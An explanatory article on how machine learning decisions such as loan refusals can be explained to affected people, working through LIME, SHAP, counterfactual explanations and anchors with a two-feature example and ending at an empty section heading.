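# Explaining Complex Machine Learning Systems to the People They Affect

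## What counts as an explanation of a machine learning system, and who needs one?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives a rule from past examples, instead of a person writing the rule. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical referral or a benefit. The people affected by these decisions usually have no training in machine learning and no access to the system. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for making the outputs of such systems understandable.

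People wanted explanations from AI systems before the term "explainable AI" existed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this wish back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. MYCIN used rules written by hand, so it could answer "why?" by listing the rules it had applied. Many of today's models contain nothing comparable to list because of how they are made.

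### How a model arrives at a refusal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan (the figures are illustrative). Her application form and credit file supply about thirty pieces of information, called features, such as her income, outstanding debt, years in her current job and number of missed payments. The bank has the same features for 50,000 earlier borrowers. It also knows whether they repaid their loans, which it cannot yet know about her.

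A learning algorithm uses those old cases to fit a formula with adjustable numbers. It estimates each earlier borrower's chance of repaying, compares the estimates with what happened, and changes the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds the numbers settle. The resulting formula is the decision function, which takes in features and returns a score. Her score is 0.71, an estimated 71 per cent chance that she will repay. The bank lends only above a threshold of 0.80, so it turns her down.

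Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this kind of decision as

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde x$ stands for the features on file, $\hat p$ for the learned formula, $\tau$ for the threshold, and 1 for a loan. The small marks over the letters matter. The tilde is there because the file may contain mistakes, so that $\tilde x$ differs from her true features $x$. The hat is there because the bank never sees the true probability $p(x)$ and has to estimate it from limited data. Even a perfect estimate would not settle her case: of a hundred applicants with a true probability of 0.71, about seventy-one would repay, and the bank refuses them all. How many such refusals to accept is a choice that people at the bank make when they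 set $\tau$, and Freiesleben and colleagues count it as an ethical one. A full account of her refusal would have to cover the file, the formula and the threshold. The explanation methods in common use deal mainly with the formula.

If the formula multiplied each of five features by a fixed weight and added the results, it would fit on a postcard. But for data of this kind, developers often choose a model such as XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small flow charts called decision trees. Five hundred trees with eight endpoints each contain 3,500 yes-or-no questions and 4,000 endpoint values. Her application reaches one endpoint in every tree, and her score comes from the sum of those five hundred small numbers. Even if the bank printed every question and value, giving her a complete and accurate record of the calculation, she still could not say how her debts affected the outcome,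 because debt may appear in hundreds of the questions, each time in combination with something else. Neural networks can be far larger. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) refers to millions of interconnected variables.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) use a modest test of understanding, which is whether a person can work out in her head what the model would return for a given input. They call a model "inscrutable" when people can't do this. Four properties make it easier. In a linear model, each extra €100 of income adds the same amount to the score. In a monotonic model, extra income always pushes the score in the same direction. In a continuous model, a tiny change in income never makes the score jump. Finally, a model with few features is easier to keep in mind than one with thirty.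 The five-hundred-tree model usually lacks all four properties.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine learning systems: secrecy by companies and states, most people's lack of the technical training to read code, and the scale and workings of the models themselves. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes her description of the third source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

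She kept these apart because they call for different remedies. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent expert advisers for people who lack the training, and simpler, perhaps less accurate, models where the existing ones are too complex. It offers less hope of reducing secrecy, which firms and governments have clear interests in preserving. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) also describes secrecy as hard to remedy, but predicts that explanations will help with both missing expertise and complexity. Selbst and Barocas point out that lenders have reasons to keep a scoring formula secret, since it may be a valuable trade secret and applicants who know it may game it. Both reasons also apply outside machine learning.

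To end the secrecy, the bank would have to publish both its source code and the model's learned numbers. The code is often the least revealing part of a machine learning system, since a short program may be enough to train and run the model, while everything specific to lending is in the learned numbers. Even releasing both would offer little to a person who cannot read them, a point that Selbst and Barocas make about regulators as well as affected people. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, likewise doubt that most users would understand published code. If the applicant hired a programmer, the programmer would still face the 3,500 questions.

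Selbst and Barocas add to Burrell's scheme a further difficulty that remains even when the model is simple. Suppose a points card deducts ten points for applying after midnight. Anyone can understand the rule, but an applicant would still want to know what the hour has to do with repaying a loan. The answer may be that late applicants in the old data repaid less often and that nobody knows why. Martens and colleagues observe that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even data scientists confuse them. A description of the model can explain why the system refused the applicant, but it cannot by itself show what makes her a bad risk, or whether she is one.

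### Kinds of explanation

In the definition Martens and colleagues use, an AI explanation shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish the explanation, the information a system provides, from the interpretation, the understanding a person takes from it. A reader can fail to understand an accurate explanation or get the wrong idea from one that is easy to follow.

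Developers can explain a system in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, such as the points card, which is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation and so serves as its own explanation. Or they can keep the complex model and afterwards run a separate method that probes its behaviour and produces a post-hoc explanation. Martens and colleagues find it ironic to address one complicated technical system by adding another. Post-hoc explanations also carry a risk that the points card does not, because they may cite a feature that the model never used. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually does.

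Explanations also differ in how much they cover. "Your loan was refused mainly because of your missed payments" is a local explanation, about one decision, while "Across all applicants, debt affects the score most" is a global explanation, about the model as a whole. The global explanation may be true but irrelevant to an applicant who has no debts. People who have been refused a loan tend to ask about their own case, so Bhatt and colleagues treat local explanations as typically the most relevant kind for them.

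A local explanation can show how a decision depended on a fact about a person without describing the model's internal calculation. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000.

### Who is asking

Tomsett and colleagues argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom, and they use a loan application as an example. Creators build the system. Operators, the lender's customer-facing staff, enter the data and receive the score. More senior employees decide what the lender does with a given score. The applicant is the "decision-subject", earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the system are "data-subjects", and examiners audit or investigate the system. The employee who deals with the applicant may therefore only be passing on a decision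 produced by someone else's rule.

For explanation, the large differences are in what people can see, what they can test and what they can do about the result.

| | Can see | Can test | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, learned numbers, training data | Any number of real or made-up cases | Change or retrain the model |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | The applicant's file, the score, perhaps an explanation on screen | The case at hand, sometimes with altered inputs | Follow the score, question it, or override it where the lender allows |
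| Auditor | Whatever the lender, a regulator or a court opens up | Past decisions, and new cases if access permits | Report faults, press for changes, give evidence |
| Affected person | The decision and some of her own data | Usually nothing, short of applying again | Change her circumstances, complain, appeal or sue |

A developer who doubts an explanation can test it by running ten thousand invented applicants through the model, while a real applicant has only her own case. Their questions also differ. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts builders, who ask whether the system works as intended, with people who want to know whether it treats them fairly and what they could do differently next time. A lawyer may reduce the applicant's disadvantage but not remove it. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites research on public defenders who had performance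 evaluations of forensic software and still struggled to build a case against it.

The research literature often uses "end users" for both the people who operate a system and the people it affects. Bhatt and colleagues first use the term for the people a model affects, then later in the same paper extend it to anyone who makes a decision with the model's output. *Transparent AI* (2025) uses it for clinicians, loan officers and other experts. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes a community of "users" that includes both hands-on operators and everyone the system affects. This ambiguity can mislead readers, because a claim that an explanation helps end users may rest entirely on evidence from doctors.

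*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system whose users are not the people it affects. The system predicts how much longer each intensive care patient needs to stay. Its end users are the clinicians who choose which patients to move to another ward, and they get a coloured chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction. The patients, whom the paper classes separately as "affected parties", do not interact with the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that designing the explanation for the clinician risks excluding the patient from it altogether.

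### What an explanation could do for an affected person

Wachter and colleagues start from the affected person's perspective and propose that an explanation should help that person understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would lead to a better result in future. Checking the data and being treated with respect are also aims. These aims require different information, so an explanation that meets one can fail to meet another.

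Understanding may be worth having for its own sake, to satisfy curiosity or to stop guessing. Checking the data requires less understanding. If the bank recorded her monthly income as €1,400 when it is €2,400, she only needs to see that number to spot the mistake, even if she knows nothing about the formula. To find out whether the mistake changed the decision, somebody has to run the model again with the right figure.

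Recourse means steps a rejected loan applicant can take to get a better decision next time, and contestation means challenging the present decision as wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the two start from opposite premises. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and asks what to change, perhaps by paying off a credit card, while an applicant contesting the refusal maintains that she would have repaid the loan without any changes. "Reduce your debts by €3,000" is useful advice for recourse but offers almost no grounds for contesting the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research on algorithmic accountability conflates explanation with contestation, and that a person can have a perfect explanation and still be unable to challenge the decision.

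Respect is the hardest purpose to define. On this view, a person is owed reasons for a decision that shapes her life, whether or not she can use them. Selbst and Barocas discuss this idea in terms of dignity and autonomy, but they do not think it can address the concerns about automated decisions by itself. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, remark that researchers have given far less attention to why people should get explanations than to how to build them. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right, arguing that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed. They accept that explanations are sometimes important, so their objection is stronger against a blanket entitlement than against a demand with a specific purpose, such as correcting a wrong income figure.

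Organisations have their own purposes for explanations, which Martens and colleagues say include winning acceptance for a system and keeping customers satisfied. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it leads an applicant to accept being wrongly refused a loan.

Why is it so hard to explain a complex model both accurately and understandably to a person it affects, even one with a legal claim to an explanation? Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies industry practice, concluded from interviews by Bhatt and colleagues that explanations have so far mostly served developers. Why is that, when developers can already see and test more of the system than anyone else?

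## How do the common methods produce an explanation?

A lender that wants to explain why a complex model refused an applicant can choose among several ready-made methods. Four of the best known are LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors, all published between 2016 and 2018. All four are post-hoc methods. Each runs altered versions of the applicant's file through the finished model and builds an explanation from the results. The methods differ in which alterations they try and what they report, so they can give four quite different explanations of the same refusal.

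The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two yes-or-no features, high income ($I$) and savings ($S$), each 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not:

$$f(I,S) = 0.2 + 0.3\,I + 0.1\,S + 0.2\,I S$$

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.2 only if the applicant has both. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

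| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.2 | Refused |
| Low | Yes | 0.3 | Refused |
| High | No | 0.5 | Approved |
| High | Yes | 0.8 | Approved |

The applicant in this example has savings but a low income, so she scores 0.3 and the lender refuses her. A model this small needs no post-hoc method, because the table explains it completely. A similar table for a model with thirty yes-or-no features would have more than a billion rows.

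### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for cases similar to one person's. In their first example, a doctor is deciding whether to trust a prediction that a patient has flu. LIME lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

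The method first generates artificial cases by altering the person's features, and runs each one through the model. It then gives every case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real person. Finally it fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. Formally, LIME picks the simple model that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_x(f, g) + \Omega(g) \quad \text{over all } g \text{ in } G$$

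Here $f$ is the lender's model, $x$ the applicant and $g$ a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}_x$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near the applicant, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out any $g$ that uses more than ten features. For a linear explanation,

$$\mathcal{L}_x(f, g) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

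where $z$ runs over the artificial cases, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of each, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall. Somebody has to choose $\sigma$.

In the loan example, let the squared distance be the number of features that differ, and set $\sigma$ to about 0.85, so that each difference divides the weight by four. The applicant's own case has weight 1. The two cases that differ in one feature have weight 1/4 each, and the case with high income and no savings, which differs in two, has weight 1/16.

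A high income adds 0.5 to the score of someone with savings but only 0.3 to the score of someone without. A straight line has to settle on one number. Cases with savings carry four-fifths of the total weight, so the fitted number is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. Savings add 0.1 at low income and 0.3 at high income, and low-income cases also carry four-fifths of the weight, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. With the constant that fits best, the result is

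$$g(I,S) = 0.168 + 0.46\,I + 0.14\,S$$

This formula gives the applicant a score of 0.308, very near her true score of 0.3. It gives someone with high income and no savings a score of 0.628, when the true score is 0.5. The fit is worst where the weight is smallest, and LIME is designed to work this way.

The lender might write to her: "Among applications similar to yours, a high income adds about 0.46 points and savings about 0.14." This describes the fitted line accurately but the model only approximately, because in the model a high income would raise her score by exactly 0.5. The lender's sentence also leaves out the choice of $\sigma$, which determines how much "similar" cases count. If all four cases had equal weight, the numbers would be 0.40 and 0.20, and with very steep weights they would approach 0.50 and 0.10. Wachter and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between how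 well the simple model fits, how easy it is to understand and how large an area it covers. She also cannot tell whether 0.46 points would have been enough unless the lender gives her the score and the threshold.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model's output can curve so sharply, even close to one case, that no straight line fits it well. They suggested measuring the fit on the artificial cases and showing the result to the user. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94 per cent of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which someone who knows the subject would recognise as irrelevant to both. In the training data, 99 per cent of the messages containing that word happened to be in the atheism group.

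### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley had devised for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. In their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this person's score and an average score. Other researchers had already applied Shapley's formula to prediction models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all express a score as a baseline plus one number per feature, and that only Shapley's numbers have three properties together: with the baseline, they add up exactly to the score; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features are, its number never falls.

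To find what income contributes, SHAP needs a score for the applicant with her income unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank, so SHAP averages the feature out. It copies the income of each person in a reference group into her file in turn, runs the model each time and takes the mean of the scores. If $J$ is the set of features that keep her own values, then the average score $v(J)$ is

$$v(J) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_J, X_{\bar J})\bigr]$$

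where $x_J$ stands for her values and $X_{\bar J}$ for values from the reference group. With $d$ features in all, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr]$$

The formula measures how far the average moves as the applicant's real values are filled in one at a time. The movement can depend on the order, so SHAP takes the mean over all orders. The fraction in front of the bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $J$ come before $j$.

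Take a reference group in which half the people have a high income and half have savings, independently of each other. All four rows of the loan table are then equally common, and there are four averages to work out:

- With both features averaged out, the score is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.45.
- With her low income filled in and savings averaged out, it is (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25.
- With her savings filled in and income averaged out, it is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55.
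- With both filled in, it is her actual score, 0.3.

If income goes first, the average moves from 0.45 to 0.25, a change of −0.20 for income, and then to 0.30, a change of +0.05 for savings. If savings go first, the average moves from 0.45 to 0.55, a change of +0.10 for savings, and then to 0.30, a change of −0.25 for income. Income's attribution is the mean of −0.20 and −0.25, which is −0.225. Savings' attribution is the mean of +0.05 and +0.10, which is +0.075. Adding both attributions to the starting average gives the final value: 0.45 − 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.

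Her letter could now read: "Your score is 0.15 below the average. Your low income accounts for −0.225 of the difference and your savings for +0.075." A high income would raise her score by 0.5, to 0.8, but from the letter she might well expect it to add only 0.225 and bring her to 0.525, just over the line. Income's attribution would rise by 0.45, from −0.225 to +0.225. The attribution of her savings would rise by the other 0.05, from 0.075 to 0.125, although her savings had not changed, because the model gives savings more weight when income is high.

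Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, trace this kind of mismatch to interactions. In their medical example, older patients have higher SHAP values for age, yet making one patient older lowers that patient's predicted risk of heart disease. In an additive model, where every feature contributes separately, the difference between a feature's SHAP values at two settings equals the effect of switching between them. A single SHAP value does not measure that effect, even in an additive model. Without the interaction term, for example, the applicant's income would have an attribution of 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15, but a high income would add 0.3. The attribution is half as large because half the reference group already has a high income.

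SHAP does not use the lender's approval threshold. If the lender approved everyone who scored above 0.25, the applicant would get her loan, but SHAP would return the same two numbers.

### The reference group

A lender could reasonably compare her with the people it approved instead of with applicants in general. Suppose everyone approved has a high income and half of them have savings. The starting average is then (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. Filling in her low income brings it to 0.25, as before. Filling in only her savings brings it to 0.8, because all the incomes SHAP copies into her file are high. Income therefore gets −0.40 if it is filled in first and −0.50 if second, which averages −0.45. Savings get +0.15 if filled in first and +0.05 if second, which averages +0.10.

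A lender could also compare her only with other low-income applicants, half of whom have savings. Nobody in that group differs from her in income, so the attribution for income is zero.

| Reference group | Average score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.45 | −0.225 | +0.075 |
| Approved applicants | 0.65 | −0.45 | +0.10 |
| Low-income applicants | 0.25 | 0 | +0.05 |

Every row correctly explains the same model's score of 0.3 for the same applicant. But "your income lowered your score by 0.45" and "your income made no difference to your score" would give her conflicting ideas of why she was refused. Neither sentence has a definite meaning until the lender says whom it compared her with. Even then, income's contribution of zero is a poor guide to the decision, because a high income would have got her the loan.

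Another choice is how to fill in the missing values. Lundberg and Lee originally defined the average so that, if the applicant's savings are known, the borrowed incomes come from people who also have savings. They then offered a shortcut that treats the features as unrelated and borrows from everyone. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that borrows from everyone as widely used, and the standard SHAP software package offers it. The shortcut can run the model on combinations of values that no real person has. For instance, the calculation for the second row of the table combines the applicant's low income with the savings of approved applicants, none of whom has a low income.

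Thirty features can be split into known and unknown in over a billion ways, so software normally estimates SHAP values or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, is a version of LIME with the weights chosen so that the fitted numbers are Shapley values.

SHAP is probably the most used of the four methods. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 64 per cent of those already using AI reported using Shapley values. Only general rankings of feature importance were more common, at 72 per cent. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, still names SHAP and LIME among the common methods.

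### Counterfactual explanations

LIME and SHAP both explain a score, while a counterfactual explanation is about the decision. It gives a change to the applicant's features that would have reversed the outcome, preferably the smallest one. If $c(x)$ is the decision for applicant $x$, and $d(x,x')$ measures how far an altered applicant $x'$ is from her, the problem is

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

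In the loan example, the number of changed features can serve as the distance. Removing the applicant's savings gives a score of 0.2, and she is still refused. Giving her a high income instead gives a score of 0.8, and she is approved. Making both changes also gets her approved, but the counterfactual is the approved case with the fewest changes, which is the one where only her income differs.

Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in 2017, borrowing the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy. Martens and Provost had published something similar in 2013 for classifiers that sort web pages, which looked for words to remove so that a page would no longer count as "adult". Wachter and colleagues wanted a method that also handled quantities such as income, and they wrote the search as

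$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the score to reach and $\lambda$ is a penalty for missing it. A computer solves this repeatedly with larger and larger values of $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. The target needs some care. With $y' = 0.5$ in the loan example, the formula would select high income and no savings, the only case that scores exactly 0.5, and the applicant would seem to need to get rid of her savings. Accepting any case on the other side of the threshold avoids this.

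The distance matters at least as much, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, an impossible figure on the usual four-point scale. Exam scores range much more widely than grade averages, so large changes in grades looked small. After the researchers adjusted for each feature's spread, the answer for the same student was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. For general use they recommend adding up the differences, each divided by the typical variation in that feature:

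$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance between people's values for feature $k$ and the median value of that feature. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which are easier to put in a letter.

The applicant's letter would read, "We refused your application because your income is low. If your income had been high and nothing else had changed, we would have approved it." From this she learns what a high income would have done, which she couldn't learn from −0.225. She doesn't learn how near she was to approval, whether some other change would also have worked, or that savings are irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about race. In their experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which is evidence that the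 model's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the predictions were independent of it. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals instead of one.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, later described a problem with it in *Anchors* (2018). LIME's numbers hold near a particular case, but a reader can't see how far from that case they still apply. Their example is a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. LIME reports that the word "not" counts towards a positive judgement of "This movie is not bad". A reader could easily apply that to a review containing "not good", where it is wrong. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already argued that the central question is whether people can predict what a model will do.

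An anchor is a rule that applies to the person and that nearly guarantees the model's decision, whatever the person's other features are. Two numbers describe a rule $A$. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as this person, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P\bigl(c(z) = c(x) \mid A(z) = 1\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = P\bigl(A(z) = 1\bigr)$$

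where $A(z) = 1$ means that case $z$ satisfies the rule. The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least some level $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. For the loan applicant there are only four candidates. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, they compare as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 50% | 100% |
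| Has savings | 50% | 50% |
| Low income | 100% | 50% |
| Low income and has savings | 100% | 25% |

Both rules that mention low income are precise enough, and "low income" alone covers more people, so it is the anchor. With thirty features, there would be too many rules to compare. The basic search therefore starts with no conditions and adds the most promising condition at each step, running sampled cases through the model to estimate precision. It stops when the samples show, at a chosen confidence level, that the rule's precision is above 0.95. Sampling takes time, and *MAnchors* (2025) proposes to save some of it by reusing rules found for earlier cases.

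The lender could tell the applicant, "We refuse applicants with a low income, whatever their savings." From this rule, unlike from the SHAP values, she can learn how the lender treats other people. For example, a friend with a low income and no savings can expect a refusal too. In a real system, the lender would have to say "almost all applicants", since a precision of 0.95 allows one exception in twenty. She also cannot tell from the rule what happens to people it does not cover. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.6, the anchor would still be "low income", but applicants with a high income and no savings would also be refused. So she cannot infer from the anchor that a high income would have got her the loan, although in her case it would have.

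Coverage, like a SHAP value, depends on the comparison population. In this example, "low income" covers half of all applicants and none of the approved ones. Ribeiro and colleagues also produced anchors for a model of 400 decision trees trained on records from Lending Club, an American lending website. One rule for predicting a bad loan had a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For a borrower with a score between 649 and 699, the rule for predicting a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. The researchers note that anchors may be longer for cases near the boundary between two decisions. Applicants who narrowly miss a loan are therefore likely to get more complicated rules than those the model rejects by a wide margin.

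## Why is a short explanation of a complex model so often unreliable?

Each letter to the loan applicant was accurate about her own case, but she would also want to know what the model does in other cases, such as if she earned more or if a friend applied. If a letter tells her that her low income counted against her, she will naturally assume that a higher income would help. Whether she can safely assume this depends on which other models could have produced the same letter.

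### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues build a mathematical definition on this idea. Suppose the applicant knows only what general kind of model the lender uses, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models of that kind. The lender's actual decision function is $f$ and her features are $x_0$. Once she knows her score, she can discard every model that would have given her a different one, which leaves

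$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ lets her also discard the models that would have come with a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation can rule out some possible models and still reveal little. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If a lender tells an applicant that the slope at her income is zero, she can rule out only trees with a step at exactly that income. She can't rule out a tree with the step one cent away, which would treat everyone else in practically the same way as the tree she excluded.

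The definition therefore looks at what the remaining models predict for other people. Draw $n$ people at random, call them $S$, and write down the list of scores that each model would give them. An explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ produce fewer different lists than the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$:

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

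An explanation meets the bar if it rules out even one pattern of scores among people very similar to the applicant. This is a low bar, and Günther and colleagues regard meeting it as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient. Faithfulness alone is not enough to meet it, since "The model gave you 0.3 because its output for you was 0.3" is perfectly faithful but rules out no pattern.

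Slopes make the simplest worked example. A gradient explanation lists, for each feature, how steeply the score rises or falls at the person's present value, and LIME approximates it when its neighbourhood is very narrow. Let $x$ be a rise in the applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros, so that $x = 0$ is her present income and $x = 0.1$ is €1,000 more. Here are two models of how many points her score would change:

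$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = x - 100x^2$$

At $x = 0$ both models have value 0 and slope 1, so the lender would send the same letter under either. At $x = 0.1$ the first gives 0.1 and the second gives $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. The extra €1,000 therefore helps her a little under the first model and hurts her badly under the second.

Now suppose she also knows that the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes, is never larger than 2 in size. Taylor's theorem then limits how far the score can stray from the straight line that the slope suggests:

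$$\bigl|f(x) - \bigl(f(0) + f'(0)\,x\bigr)\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot x^2 = x^2$$

At $x = 0.1$ the margin is 0.01, so her score must rise by between 0.09 and 0.11 points. The model $g$ has a second derivative of −200, so it is ruled out. The reported slope is 1 in both situations, and it was useful because of a fact about the model that the explanation did not contain.

### Which methods are informative for which models

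Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for slopes, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. They distinguish counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be the closest possible from those that only lead to a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
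| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees with a depth limit; functions with limited steepness, if the person also learns the counterfactual's score |
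| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

Limiting the steepness is not enough to rescue slopes, because a function can rise at exactly the applicant's income and turn downwards immediately afterwards.

The problem is less obvious with SHAP, which uses the model's output for many altered files. But all those files, apart from the ones that go into the overall average, share at least one value with the applicant. If incomes and debts are recorded to the cent, practically nobody else shares any exact value with her. A deep enough tree can therefore give each person on any finite list any score, using cells too small to affect her SHAP values. The problem remains even in additive models, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. She learns what an income of €31,412 contributed, but a deep tree may treat €31,413 quite differently.

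With a simple enough model, by contrast, SHAP values do support conclusions. The applicant with savings and a low income scored 0.3 and received attributions of −0.225 for income and +0.075 for savings, measured against an evenly mixed reference group. Suppose she knows that the model uses only those two yes-or-no features and that scores lie between 0 and 1. If $a$ is the score of someone with neither a high income nor savings, the two attributions force the score for high income without savings to be $0.9 - 2a$ and the score for both to be $a + 0.6$. These three models all fit her letter:

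| Income | Savings | Lender's model | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Low | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High | No | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Since $a$ cannot be negative, the score in the last row is at least 0.6, which is above the lender's threshold of 0.5. She can therefore prove that a high income would have got her the loan. But she cannot say what would happen to a friend with a high income and no savings, whose score could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. She needed algebra, the reference group and a complete list of the features to learn even this much.

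An anchor with 95 per cent precision can fail for exactly the people a reader has in mind, even though it looks more dependable because it covers a whole group. The permitted exceptions can be anywhere in that group. Only perfect precision rules them out.

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant more if it is guaranteed to give the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If raising her income to £45,000 is certainly the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, she knows that any smaller change would leave the refusal in place. Without that guarantee, she knows the outcome only at £45,000, and an income of £46,000 might bring another refusal. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches by heuristics and cannot guarantee that its answer is the closest.

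Collecting more explanations does not help in the worst case. The negative results in the table still hold when the recipient sees explanations for any finite number of people, as long as anchors do not overlap.

### What feature attributions cannot tell a reader

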